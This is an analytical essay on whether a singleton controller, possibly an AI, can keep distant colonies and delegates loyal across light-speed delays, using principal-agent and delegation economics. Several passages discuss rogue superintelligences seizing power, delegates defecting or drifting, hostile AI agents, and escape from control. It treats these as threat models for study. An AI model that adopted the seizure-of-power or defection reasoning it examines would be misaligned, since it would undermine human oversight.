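# Delegation in a singleton: can a central controller keep distant agents to its goals?

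## What a singleton is and why it has to delegate

In writing on the long-term future of humanity, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its political sense in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) and named two powers that such an agency would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

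A world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, is the obvious example, but Bostrom's term is broader. A superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind running on a computer, if it became powerful enough to dominate the world. Two of his examples have no ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values and together be the agency. Or a moral code might spread to everybody. If the code required its followers to favour one another, and they could check who complied, outsiders would gain by joining.

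A singleton also does not have to be monolithic. Bostrom allows that it could contain many different independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and that a machine at the top might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. A singleton that wants only peace and a ban on certain weapons has far less to police than one that wants every star put to the same use.

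A singleton is attractive because it solves coordination problems. Independent powers can fall into arms races, or into a race to colonise space that burns up the resources they are competing for, and an agency above them all could stop both. But everything would then depend on that one agency, and if it were bad, there would be no neighbours to overtake it or take in its refugees. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

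Bostrom also thought that a singleton, once formed, might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. That condition assumes away most of the problem. An agency that can prevent every internal threat can already stop its governors and colonies from overthrowing it, so asking whether a singleton can hold off its own rebels is circular. If a colony breaks away and the centre cannot stop it, the world order is no longer a singleton, and perhaps never was one. Bostrom likewise said that a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach.

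The question is therefore how far, and for how long, an agency that starts out alone at the top can spread before it loses one of the two powers. It may well lose the second first, since colonies that never consider revolt could still ignore the centre's wishes on most things that matter to it.

The controller is the agency at the top, whether a government, a group or an AI. A delegate is anything that acts for the controller at a distance, such as a provincial governor, a colony, a probe or a copy of the controller. Delegates are unavoidable in a large domain because nothing travels faster than light. A signal takes years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a delegate there has to settle most matters before an answer can arrive.

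### The principal-agent problem

The controller faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose aims differ from the principal's and whose knowledge and conduct the principal cannot fully see.

Suppose a woman owns a café in a town two hours away and hires a manager to run it. She wants profit. He wants his wage, and would also like to close early on quiet afternoons. She cannot see whether he does. This is hidden action, and economists call the temptation it creates moral hazard. He also knows things she does not. An office block may have opened across the road, so that takings that look good to her should have been much higher. He may have done his last job badly. This is hidden information, and when it concerns what sort of agent the principal is hiring, it is usually called adverse selection.

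The problem arises only when the manager's aims differ from the owner's and she can't see everything he does. If he wanted exactly what she wants, his private knowledge would help her. If she could see everything, she could pay him only for the afternoons he stayed open.

She has three ordinary remedies. She can give him an incentive, such as a share of the takings. She can monitor him by checking the till records or having a friend drop in for coffee. Or she can choose more carefully whom she hires, by asking for references and starting with a trial month. All three cost something, and simple arithmetic shows how much an incentive can cost.

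Suppose working hard costs a manager the equivalent of £100 a week and raises the chance of a good week from one half to three quarters. The owner sees only whether the week was good. She can pay a bonus for a good week but cannot fine him for a bad one. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by a quarter, so the bonus must be at least £400 to make up for his effort. If he works hard, she pays it in three weeks out of four on average, or £300 a week, which is £200 more than his effort costs him. That £200 is an agency rent, the extra an agent collects because the principal cannot see how hard he works.

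A second loss is easier to miss. Unless a good week brings her at least £1,200 more than a bad one, the bonus costs her more than it earns, and she does better to put up with the early closing. But the work would be worth its cost if the difference were anything above £400, so useful work goes undone when the difference is between £400 and £1,200.

In a survey of what this branch of economics can tell us about AI, Tom Davidson and a co-author say that these rents grow as the task becomes more complex and harder to monitor, and shrink when the principal can auction the job among several similar agents. A remote colony's rents would probably be high, because it is hard to monitor and often the only candidate for the work in its region.

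Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the same analysis, together with the common law of agency, to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, where the principal is still a person or a company. Rauba and Cepenas (2026) argue that the problem also arises between AI agents working towards a shared goal, because each holds private information that is hard to observe and their preferences can diverge. If they are right, a controller can face the problem even when it and all its delegates are AIs.

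The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that agency losses are typically limited. He asks the reader to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson suspects that the child would do better by hiring cleverer agents. He was answering a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence at human expense, but the example also suits a singleton rather well. If it holds, a controller does not need to be cleverer than its delegates to benefit from them.

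This reassurance depends on conditions that a distant delegate may not meet. Davidson and the co-author point out that most of the models behind Hanson's view assume somebody will enforce the contract. The child monarch has courts and other loyal adults nearby, but a controller has no court above it, and any force it uses has to travel to where the delegate is.

Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent might take. The two writers asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a case where she does not, taken loosely from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A principal rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide, thinking only of carbon capture. She does not know of a chemical reaction that would also cut carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, so her reward unintentionally gives the agent a reason to cause a catastrophe. Garrett replied that such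 a model is easy to write down, and that nobody should read the literature as ruling out such outcomes. The models also seldom have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and after a long search the two writers found only two papers with one.

Agency rents also don't measure the harm an agent can do with the money. If a worker saves up wages, buys a gun and shoots the employer, the harm to the employer doesn't count as an agency rent. For a singleton, this gap matters more than the others because its supremacy is at stake. A governor who skims a modest amount every year, well within the range Hanson would expect, may after a century own a fleet that could be used against the singleton.

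### The "Irrationality Game" exchange

Users of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, had an early argument about whether a singleton could escape the problem altogether. It took place in "The Irrationality Game", a thread opened by a user named Will_Newsome on 3 October 2010. Players posted a belief with a rough probability, and readers upvoted the comments they disagreed with, so the beliefs the forum found least reasonable scored highest. The thread drew more than 900 comments.

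One player put 90% probability on the claim that a singleton AI is not a stable equilibrium, and is therefore very unlikely to dominate the part of the universe that we could ever affect. Another replied that it was the most stable equilibrium imaginable. When pressed for reasons, the sceptic argued, roughly, that an AI trying to dominate the physical universe is limited by the speed of light, so it needs sub-agents in many places, each with a sub-goal. Strict control limits how it can design these agents and what they can do, which makes them worse at their tasks. But if it gives them real autonomy, they may act against its higher goals. Armies face the same choice, since units that can decide for themselves in the field generally fight better than units that must wait for orders. The sceptic concluded that a singleton AI cannot escape the principal-agent problem.

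The main reply was that the sceptic had wrongly generalised from humans to all agents. On this view, most of our trouble with agents arises because evolution shaped each of us as a separate replicator with interests of its own. Ant colonies largely avoid this trouble, and a designer who builds delegates from scratch could leave the selfishness out.

The next example was cancer, in which parts turn against a whole that shares their genes. The reply was that good engineering could prevent this too, because software can already copy itself with almost no errors. But a sub-agent far from home has to adjust to conditions that nobody foresaw, and perfect copying does not help with that. By then the dispute had shifted from whether a singleton could last to what it would have to give up. One participant described the extreme case of delegates that keep all their instructions in read-only memory,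 regularly wipe everything else, keep no long-term records and destroy themselves if their backup copies disagree. Such a delegate would be loyal but nearly incapable of learning. The other side agreed that this was a sacrifice but thought an AI might well make it if it would otherwise lose control and the universe's resources would be used up in a race between rivals.

The sceptic's argument is strongest at the start, where it rests on physics. The claim that control makes delegates less effective is a reasonable generalisation from armies and other organisations, but it doesn't show that a singleton would be unstable. An ineffective delegate loses only if it faces a rival, so a singleton with no rivals in reach can tolerate a good deal of ineffectiveness, at least until one of its own delegates becomes a rival.

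The reply is also incomplete, because delegates designed without selfishness can still deviate from the controller's goals for other reasons.

### Defection, drift and error

A colony might owe the centre a yearly shipment of fuel and one year fail to send it. The governor may want the fuel for a project of her own. Or the colony may always have had the right to keep a reserve for emergencies, and over three centuries its officials have interpreted "emergency" a little more broadly each time, until they keep the whole shipment. Or the governor may have misread a message and sincerely believe that the centre told her to wait. From a distance, the centre can see only that the fuel has not arrived, so it cannot tell which of these happened.

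Any conduct by a delegate that departs from the controller's goals is a deviation, whatever the cause. There are three kinds. Defection is deliberate deviation by a delegate that wants something other than what the controller wants. Drift is a gradual change in a delegate's goals through copying errors, learning or reinterpretation. Honest error occurs when a delegate has sound goals but mistaken beliefs or poor judgment.

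The remedy depends on the cause. Threats and rewards can work on a defector, who is weighing gains against losses, but they do little for a governor who is already trying her best with bad information. She needs better information, permission to ask, or simpler instructions. Punishing her may do harm, because it gives every other governor a reason to hide mistakes. To prevent drift, the controller has to protect the goals themselves, for instance with exact copies, regular comparison against an original, or limits on what a delegate may change in itself.

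Drift can end in defection once the delegate notices that it no longer wants what the centre wants and acts accordingly. The distinction still matters because even a perfect loyalty test before departure would catch only delegates that already planned to defect, and would miss one that was loyal that day but changed its mind two hundred years later.

These distinctions clarify much of the forum argument. The reply about evolved selfishness was about defection, and the points about cancer and copying were about drift. The example of the officer in the field who cannot wait for orders is mostly about error, since headquarters knows less than he does and its orders arrive late.

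A controller that intends to send out delegates anyway proceeds in roughly this order. It first works out the response time, which runs from the start of a deviation until the controller's intervention arrives. It then decides how much discretion to allow, meaning the range of actions a delegate may choose without asking. Next it sets rewards and punishments that still work despite the delay. Where those are not enough, it tries to build delegates that don't want to deviate, tests them while they are still within reach, and finds a way to keep their goals fixed after they leave. It then has to judge whether competition among the colonies will favour the ones that deviate anyway. Last, it stations overseers beside its delegates to watch them and stop forbidden acts on the spot, and prepares to contain any rebel that gets past them.

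## Working out the response time and how much to leave to the delegate

### How long an answer takes

When a colony starts to deviate, something at the colony has to notice, the news has to travel home at the speed of light, and then a force has to travel out at whatever speed it can manage. For a colony at distance d, with c for the speed of light and v for the speed of the force, the response time is

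T = detection time + d/c + d/v

This is the minimum response time, because it assumes the controller spends no time deliberating or equipping the force. If the force travels at half the speed of light, it takes twice as long as the news, so the whole response takes three times the light delay, plus the detection time.

| Place | One-way light delay | Response at half light speed, without detection |
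|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | about 10 minutes to an hour |
| Nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 13 years |
| Far edge of the Milky Way, seen from the opposite edge | 100,000 years | 300,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 7.5 million years |

Existing spacecraft come nowhere near half the speed of light and take months to reach Mars. News from Mars arrives almost instantly by comparison, so the force's travel time is nearly the whole delay. A governor there could ask about most things and have an answer within the hour, while one at the nearest star would wait more than eight years.

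Some places are permanently out of reach because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Light that leaves now can only ever reach places within a limit that astronomers call the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts this limit at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), or roughly 16 billion light-years away today. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond it.

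A controller's reach is shorter still, because news of a rebellion has to arrive before the force leaves, and both journeys use up the same remaining time. Even if both move at light speed, the controller can't answer a rebellion that starts today more than about 8 billion light-years away. If the force travels at a steady half of light speed, the limit is a little over 5 billion light-years. These limits also shrink over time. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, points out that accessible matter continually crosses the horizon until only isolated clusters of galaxies remain. A singleton that spans several clusters will therefore eventually lose contact between them, even if its delegates are loyal.

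Inside a galaxy, the main concern is how much a rebel can grow before the controller responds, since the horizon doesn't matter at that scale. Suppose a colony 10 light-years away rebels, the rebellion goes unnoticed for one year, and the controller's force travels at half light speed. The news takes 10 years to reach the controller and the force takes 20 years to arrive, so the response time is 31 years. A rebel whose machinery doubles every year would double 31 times by then, growing to about two billion times its original size. If it doubled every ten years, it would grow less than ninefold. At the world economy's recent rate, doubling roughly every twenty years, it would nearly triple.

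A star system has plenty of room for machinery to grow by a factor of two billion. A thousand tonnes would become about two trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of an asteroid a dozen kilometres across.

The controller also has to choose the size of its force knowing little about what it will face. It launches in year 11, using news that shows the rebel as it was in year 1, and that news is thirty years old when the force arrives in year 31. The rebel can see the launch in year 21, which gives it ten years to prepare.

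The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how far out a controller can safely settle. Suppose it can send a force a thousand times as strong as a rebel is at the start. The rebel needs about ten doublings to catch up. If it doubles every ten years, the controller has a century, which is enough for a colony about 33 light-years away. If it doubles every year, the controller has ten years and the limit is about 3 light-years. The nearest star is farther than that, so the controller could not safely settle any other star system.

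Even then, T is only the time until the force reaches the colony, and the rebels may have left by the time it arrives. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum essay on how probes might spread between galaxies, notes that a probe with a head start stays ahead of later ones launched from the original system at the same speed. A force travelling at half light speed would therefore never catch rebels who flee outward at that speed.

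### Stale orders against biased delegates

Most of what a colony does has nothing to do with rebellion, and there the delay that matters is 2d/c, the time for a question to reach the centre and an answer to come back. The controller can make the colony wait, send orders based on old news, or let the governor decide.

The economist Bengt Holmström modelled this choice in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), and Anesi and Seidmann (2009) summarise his model in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. It fits the fuel shipment from the previous section. Let θ be the share of its fuel that the colony needs to keep, between 0 and 1. Only the governor can see θ. The centre wants the colony to keep exactly θ, but the governor would like to keep θ + b, where b is her bias. The centre's loss is the square of the gap between what the colony keeps and what it needs, so doubling the gap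 quadruples the loss. The model has no payments or punishments, so the centre can only choose what the governor is allowed to do.

If the governor decides freely, she always keeps b too much, and the centre loses b². If the centre decides without knowing θ, its best order is to keep the average amount, and its expected loss is the variance of θ. So the centre should delegate when b² is smaller than that variance, even if the governor isn't loyal.

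Distance makes the ignorance worse. To see how much, suppose conditions at the colony wander at random, so that each year adds a variance of s² to whatever the centre last knew. The latest news is already d/c old when it arrives, and the order takes another d/c to get back, so the colony acts on information of age 2d/c. Orders then cost 2s²d/c, while delegation still costs b². The two are equal at

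d = cb² / 2s²

Beyond the break-even distance, leaving decisions to a biased governor works better than sending orders that are out of date when they arrive. With b = 0.1 and s² = 0.001 a year, that distance is 5 light-years, just past the nearest star. Doubling the bias quadruples it to 20 light-years. These numbers are invented for illustration, and no economist has measured s² for a colony.

The break-even distance depends heavily on how conditions wander at random. Many conditions, such as the weather, return to an average, so old news about them gets worse only up to a point. If the variance never rises above 0.04, then at any distance a governor with a bias of more than 0.2 is worse than an order to keep the average amount. Other conditions hardly change at all. The orbit of a planet is predictable for thousands of years, so the centre can command anything that depends only on orbits,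 however far away it is. The break-even distance therefore differs for each kind of decision, and a sensible controller would keep some decisions and delegate others.

Drift keeps adding to the governor's bias for as long as the colony exists, while the age of the centre's information stays at 2d/c. A colony that should decide for itself in its first century might therefore do better under outdated orders from the centre in its tenth, if it would still obey them.

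The centre could also ask the governor what she sees and then decide. This would be the natural arrangement if signals were instant, but a biased governor has a reason to distort her reports. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and b = 0.1. If the centre believed exact figures, she would add 0.1 to each, so the centre cannot rely on them. In the standard model of such reports, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, she can credibly convey only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The centre then orders the colony to keep 0.15 or 0.65 accordingly, and its expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.010 if it let her decide.

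Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this does not depend on the particular numbers used here. A principal does better to delegate than to ask for reports as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, report that his result is stronger when conditions are uniformly distributed, as they are here: full delegation beats asking for reports whenever the reports would convey any information. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. None of these results depends on delay, so a controller with instant communication would still often have reason to let its governors decide. The delay imposed by the speed of light strengthens the case for delegation.

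Letting delegates decide also changes how hard they work. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a project will approve whatever her subordinate suggests, for fear of picking something worse, so he has real authority even though she could overrule him. The more urgent the decision, the less she investigates first. A controller light-years away is in this position for almost every decision. Even if it owns every mine in the colony, it may have to approve whatever the governor proposes.

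In their model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Some invented numbers show how this can hurt the centre. Suppose a governor left alone finds a project with probability 0.8, and her favourite is worth three quarters as much to the centre as the best one. The centre can expect 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the full value. Now suppose the centre finds the best project itself a quarter of the time and then overrules her. If her effort falls by a quarter, her chance of finding a project drops to 0.6. The centre gets 0.25 from its own discoveries and about 0.34 from hers, or 0.59 in total. This is slightly less than it would get by never interfering, even before subtracting the resources it spends on searching. If it finds the best project half the time and her effort falls by half, it gets 0.65 before subtracting those resources.

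Aghion and Tirole argue that firms should take on more subordinates than the boss can properly watch, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to meddle. A controller with distant colonies can make the same promise without overloading itself, because distance already limits how much it can meddle.

They also consider a boss who lets the subordinate act first and can stop him later at a high cost. She stops him only when the stakes are larger than that cost. Stopping the governor of the colony 10 light-years away takes a twenty-year expedition, so the centre will tolerate any deviation that does less harm than the expedition costs. A governor who can work this out may deviate up to that limit. Whether the threat of later punishment could restrain the governor is a question of incentives.

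Aghion and Tirole's rule is to delegate decisions that matter little to the principal and a lot to the agent, and to keep those where the agent's choice would hurt others. They note that companies traditionally leave manufacturing and purchasing to their divisions but keep long-term investment and bargaining with unions at headquarters. A controller following the same rule would leave mining and housing to the governor and keep the right to launch new colonies or build warships. Unfortunately, those decisions would also be the hardest to take back.

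### Limiting what the delegate may do

The controller can give the governor a list of permitted actions to pick from, instead of complete freedom or a single order. If θ is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best list allows any action up to a cap of 1 − b. Earlier economists had shown this for fixed rules, and Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that adding chance to the rule doesn't improve it.

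With b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9. When the colony needs less than 0.8 of its fuel, which happens four times in five, the governor keeps 0.1 too much, for a loss of 0.01 each time. When the need is 0.8 or more, she would like to keep at least 0.9, so the cap holds her to 0.9. Her mistakes are then much smaller on average, because 0.9 is the middle of the range from 0.8 to 1 and is what the centre would order if it knew only that the need was at least 0.8. Needs below 0.8 contribute 0.0080 to the expected loss and higher needs about 0.0007, for a total of about 0.0087. The expected loss is 0.010 with full discretion and 0.083 with no discretion, where the colony always keeps half its fuel.

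For any bias b up to a half, the expected loss with the best cap is b² − 4b³/3. The saving from the cap is small when the governor is nearly loyal and becomes large as the bias grows.

| Bias b | One fixed order | Orders based on her reports | Full discretion | Discretion up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
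| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.3, full discretion is worse than a fixed order, but capped discretion is still much better than either. At b = 0.5, the cap is so low that the governor has no choice left. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) shows that a simple range of permitted actions is also best in a wider class of problems, provided the two parties' preferences are close enough.

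Somebody has to enforce the cap. In the economists' models the agent cannot choose a forbidden action, and in a company the bank can refuse a payment that exceeds the cap, but a colony can ignore a cap sent by radio. The result therefore applies only to limits that the controller built into the delegate or its equipment before departure, or that an overseer on the spot can enforce.

The calculation also assumes that the controller knows the delegate's bias, which is a strong assumption. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies the theory to an AI whose bias is uncertain and finds that the expected loss from full discretion is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.05, compared with 0.01 if the bias were known to be 0.1. Testing that narrows the spread is therefore worthwhile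 even if it doesn't reduce the average bias.

A controller may know just as little about the conditions its delegates will meet. For a principal with no idea how likely different conditions are, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) recommends guaranteeing the agent some default actions and choosing at random how much further discretion to allow. Randomising had no benefit in Goltsman and colleagues' model, where the principal knew the odds. It helps here because whatever fixed limit the principal chose, the conditions it handles worst could be the ones that arise. A controller with many colonies could get a similar benefit by setting different limits for different colonies.

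A governor who wants slightly too much fuel is mildly disloyal, but a delegate could also be hostile. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that wants either to help its designer or to hurt them, when the designer cannot tell which, and looks for ways to bound the damage by limiting its information and discretion. In the fuel example, suppose the governor may keep any amount from 0.1 to 0.9. The lower limit does no harm if she is merely biased, since she would never want to keep less. If she is hostile, she will always choose the limit farther from what the colony needs, for an expected loss of about 0.44. Allowing this range is therefore better than giving a fixed order only if the chance that she is hostile is below about 17%. This calculation assumes that the worst she can do is mismanage the fuel. If she could use it to build a fleet, the acceptable chance would be far smaller.

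*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only to an agent that is almost perfectly aligned with it. But it also finds that a capable, somewhat misaligned agent may have the higher expected value when it can reach problems that the principal or a more loyal agent cannot. Hanson's child monarch with clever ministers is in much the same position as this principal, and a controller that wants to develop a distant star certainly is.

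A perfectly loyal agent isn't always best, even by the economists' own standards. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study an agent who has to make an effort to learn the conditions. If he stays uninformed, he will take whichever permitted action looks best to him on average, so the principal may forbid that action and the ones close to it to give him more reason to learn. When his bias is small, the best list of permitted actions does have such a gap. Forbidding his favourite uninformed choice hurts the principal less if he is slightly biased than if he is unbiased, because an unbiased agent's favourite is also hers. They show that, for some levels of required effort, she prefers the agent with a small bias. A controller that could build a perfectly loyal but lazy delegate might do well to consider this, although it could presumably also build one that isn't lazy.

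### Delegates that cannot adapt

A controller that distrusts all of this can try to remove all discretion, using a design like the read-only delegate from the forum thread. That delegate carries three copies of its instructions and destroys itself if they differ.

Each part guards against a different cause of deviation. Read-only memory stops the delegate from rewriting its own goals. Regularly wiping all other memory stops what it learns or concludes from building up over the centuries into a new purpose. The three copies allow it to catch accidental damage. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a year, and the delegate compares them every year, corruption will go undetected only if all three fail in the same way in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is below one in a billion billion.

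A delegate that destroys itself whenever its three copies disagree will last about 330,000 years on average, because one copy or another fails about three times in a million years. That's long enough for most purposes. The delegate could last even longer by using the two matching copies to repair the third, but this would need a part that can write to the memory, which the design was meant to avoid. Comparing the copies also cannot catch a mistake that was in the instructions from the start, since all three contain it.

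The larger loss, as participants in the thread pointed out, comes from conditions that nobody foresaw, and it grows as the instructions age. Orders from a centre 10 light-years away use information about twenty years old, but a thousand years after launch, the read-only delegate is following a thousand-year-old plan. In the discretion model, the delegate has almost no bias but its variance keeps growing, so in the long run it may well do worse than a colony that waits for stale orders.

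The controller could let the delegate accept new instructions by radio, but then anybody who can forge the controller's signature can take over the delegate, and a nearby rebel would have good reason to try. A strictly fixed delegate suits a narrow job such as relaying signals, but it would be a poor choice for founding a civilisation.

Another option is to confine adaptability to one delegate per star system. A commenter on *Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself*, a forum post about what an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would do after seizing power, proposed sending each system one copy of the controller to do the thinking and a fleet of much simpler self-replicating probes to do the work. This limits the number of delegates capable of a sophisticated betrayal, but it does not constrain the copy. The dilemma, according to the post, is that more capable agents need closer supervision,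 while less capable ones need less supervision but also accomplish less.

### Sending nobody

The other extreme is to stay at home. Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a strong world government might well choose this. Human organisations have grown steadily larger, he says, and most people want more regulation of shared problems, so much stronger global governance is likely within centuries. Such a government would probably manage economic competition, population growth and the drift of values. Artificial life would make such control seem more urgent, because selection among artificial creatures could be very fast.

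Independent colonies would threaten all of it. A colony could allow a population explosion, let its values change, or build industries that outcompete those at home, so the authorities would want to control colonies tightly or have none. Hanson thinks tight control would be very hard. The centre cannot approve every distant decision, and colonists cannot take part in government as equals without slowing it to the speed of their messages. Even a single lasting failure could undo every success, because a group that escapes control and keeps expanding may eventually outgrow everyone who stayed. Such an escape becomes more likely with more colonies, greater distances and better technology. A government that values its rules highly may therefore ban interstellar colonisation beyond some manageable limit.

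Hanson offers this partly as material for stories, and he supports it with the speculation that if any UFOs are alien craft, their makers must have kept such a ban for millions of years. That is weak evidence, but the argument about colonies doesn't depend on it and is consistent with the growth arithmetic above. If rebels double every year, the "manageable limit" might be the edge of the solar system.

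A ban still leaves the government with a control problem, because it has to stop everybody who could launch a ship, but those people all live within minutes or hours of its police. It has to stop them before launch, since a fast ship with a head start may be impossible to catch, and it has to succeed every time. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thousands of people escape every year from North Korea, which has the strictest emigration rules in the world, and asked what sort of tyranny could bring that number to zero forever. The comparison is a bit unfair because walking across a border is much easier than building a starship, though the difference may shrink as technology improves.

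*Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself* goes further and claims that a prudent rogue superintelligence would stay on one planet, or in an even smaller space. It argues that if one AI could seize the world easily and quickly, the means of doing so would still exist afterwards, and every capable agent in the victor's fleet would have them. Supervisors would make the problem worse, because a rebellious supervisor would already command a group of possible accomplices. The master could supervise the agents itself, but this would take up attention that it needs for everything else. And since it cannot react faster than light, agents that pretend to comply could strike before it knew. The post concludes that the prize of becoming the singleton is so great that scattering possible rivals across space isn't worth the risk. It suggests that this might explain why we see no aliens, because hostile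 AIs killed them all and each AI then barricaded itself in.

The commenter with the simpler probes disagreed, arguing that copies of the master would start with its goals, that it could vet its simpler agents thoroughly, and that a lone defector would be surrounded by loyal systems. At worst, the master would lose one region and keep its backups. The reply was that copies in different surroundings will slowly diverge and may then persuade each other, and that because the rebels "only have to be lucky once," defences that work virtually every time are not enough.

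Whether that is right depends on how much damage one successful rebellion would do. Suppose each colony has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting a rebellion that destroys the centre. With a thousand colonies, the centre has about a 63% chance of falling within 100,000 years, and staying at home looks wise. But if a typical successful rebellion costs the centre only one star system, the expected loss over the same period is about one colony in a thousand, and staying at home would make no sense. The delay also protects the centre as well as a distant rebel. An attack at half light speed from 10 light-years away takes twenty years, and the centre can see it coming for the last ten. The commenter seems to be right if the centre is much larger than any one colony. The case for staying at home is stronger if a small rebel can grow quickly enough to overtake everyone else.

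The claim that delay and numbers make agents too dangerous to deploy among the stars also implies that they are too dangerous on one planet for a sufficiently fast AI. A signal takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, which is long enough for a fast computer to perform tens of millions of steps. The master should then shrink to something like a single building, giving up most of what it had seized power for. The argument also explains the missing aliens only if every rogue AI reaches the same cautious conclusion, since a single bold one might be visible from very far away.

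Staying at home could also make a civilisation less safe. Hanson accepts that a civilisation that bans expansion will be at a great disadvantage if it ever meets one that didn't, and he estimates that we would meet such a civilisation in roughly a billion years, if we last that long. He thinks a government might not care about anything so remote. In Olson's model of life spreading through the universe, civilisations that don't expand end up with a negligible share of the universe's resources. Olson comes close to assuming this result, since he takes it that fast expanders will dominate, but it is hard to dispute that one planet, or even one star system, is tiny compared with a galaxy.

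How much a singleton loses by staying home depends on what it wants. One that cares only about keeping peace at home could lose little until neighbouring civilisations arrive. One that wants to use as much matter as possible would give up nearly everything it wants, and more matter moves out of reach every year it waits.

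## Rewarding and punishing delegates across long delays

A governor who knows that the centre will tolerate any deviation less harmful than the expense of an expedition may still behave well if she has something to lose. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler developed this idea for policemen and inspectors in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). An inspector who takes bribes risks losing his job, but he loses no income if he can immediately earn the same wage elsewhere. Becker and Stigler proposed paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere and requiring each to post a bond when he took the job. The extra pay would roughly equal the interest on the bond. An honest official would get the capital back as a pension, which gives him a reason to stay honest in his last year, when he has no future salary to lose.

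Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to ordinary firms in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). If every firm pays above the going rate so that workers have more to lose from dismissal, wages rise until some people cannot find work, and the risk of unemployment discourages everyone else from shirking. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage.

A controller could do the same with its governors by making the post worth more to them than anything they could have without it. But the controller also has to be able to remove a governor from the post, and distance delays the removal.

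### The loyalty condition

Suppose a governor's post gives her a reward worth w a year more than she would have without it. She is somewhat impatient, so a reward that arrives a year from now is worth only δ times as much to her as the same reward today. The number δ is her discount factor. If she expects to keep the post forever, it is worth

w + δw + δ²w + … = w/(1 − δ)

With w = 1 and δ = 0.95, that comes to 20, or twenty years' reward.

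Now suppose she can make a one-off gain of G by deviating, perhaps by selling a fuel shipment that she owes the centre. The centre finds out with probability p and ends her reward T years after the sale. She keeps collecting until then, so she risks only the rewards from year T onwards, which are worth δ^T × w/(1 − δ) to her today. She therefore stays loyal as long as

G ≤ p × δ^T × w/(1 − δ)

The table gives the largest gain that this deters, in years of reward, when p = 0.8 and w = 1.

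| Delay before the reward stops | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 800 |
| 10 years | 9.6 | 792 |
| 100 years | 0.09 | 724 |
| 1,000 years | effectively 0 | 294 |

At a delay of a century, the governor with a discount factor of 0.95 would betray the controller for a gain worth about five weeks' reward. To deter a betrayal that gains her 16, the controller would have to raise her reward from 1 to 169 a year.

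A delayed threat can still deter a very patient delegate. With an annual discount factor of 0.999, the threat loses only about a tenth of its force over a century and keeps more than a third after a thousand years. A long-lived machine might be that patient, though few humans are.

δ also has to account for the chance that the reward will stop for some other reason. If the governor thinks there is a 1% chance each year that the centre will collapse or break its promises, δ cannot be above 0.99, however patient she is. The largest gain deterred at a delay of a century then falls from 724 to 29. A controller that wants to deter distant delegates therefore needs to convince them that it will still exist and keep its promises long after they deviate.

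The delay before punishment also depends on what the controller takes away. In the previous section's example of a colony 10 light-years away, a deviation goes unnoticed for a year and a force can't arrive until year 31. If the punishment has to wait for the force, it deters an impatient governor (δ = 0.95) from gains of up to 3.3. If her reward is instead a stream of new inventions sent by radio, the centre can stop sending them in year 11 and they stop arriving in year 21, which deters gains of up to 5.4. If she has left something equally valuable at the centre, such as an estate or a family, the centre can take it in year 11, which raises the limit to 9.1, so this form of hostage-taking works better over long distances than an army does.

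A threat to stop a reward is also more believable than a threat to send an expedition. An expedition is expensive and may no longer be worth sending once the damage has happened, while stopping a reward usually saves money.

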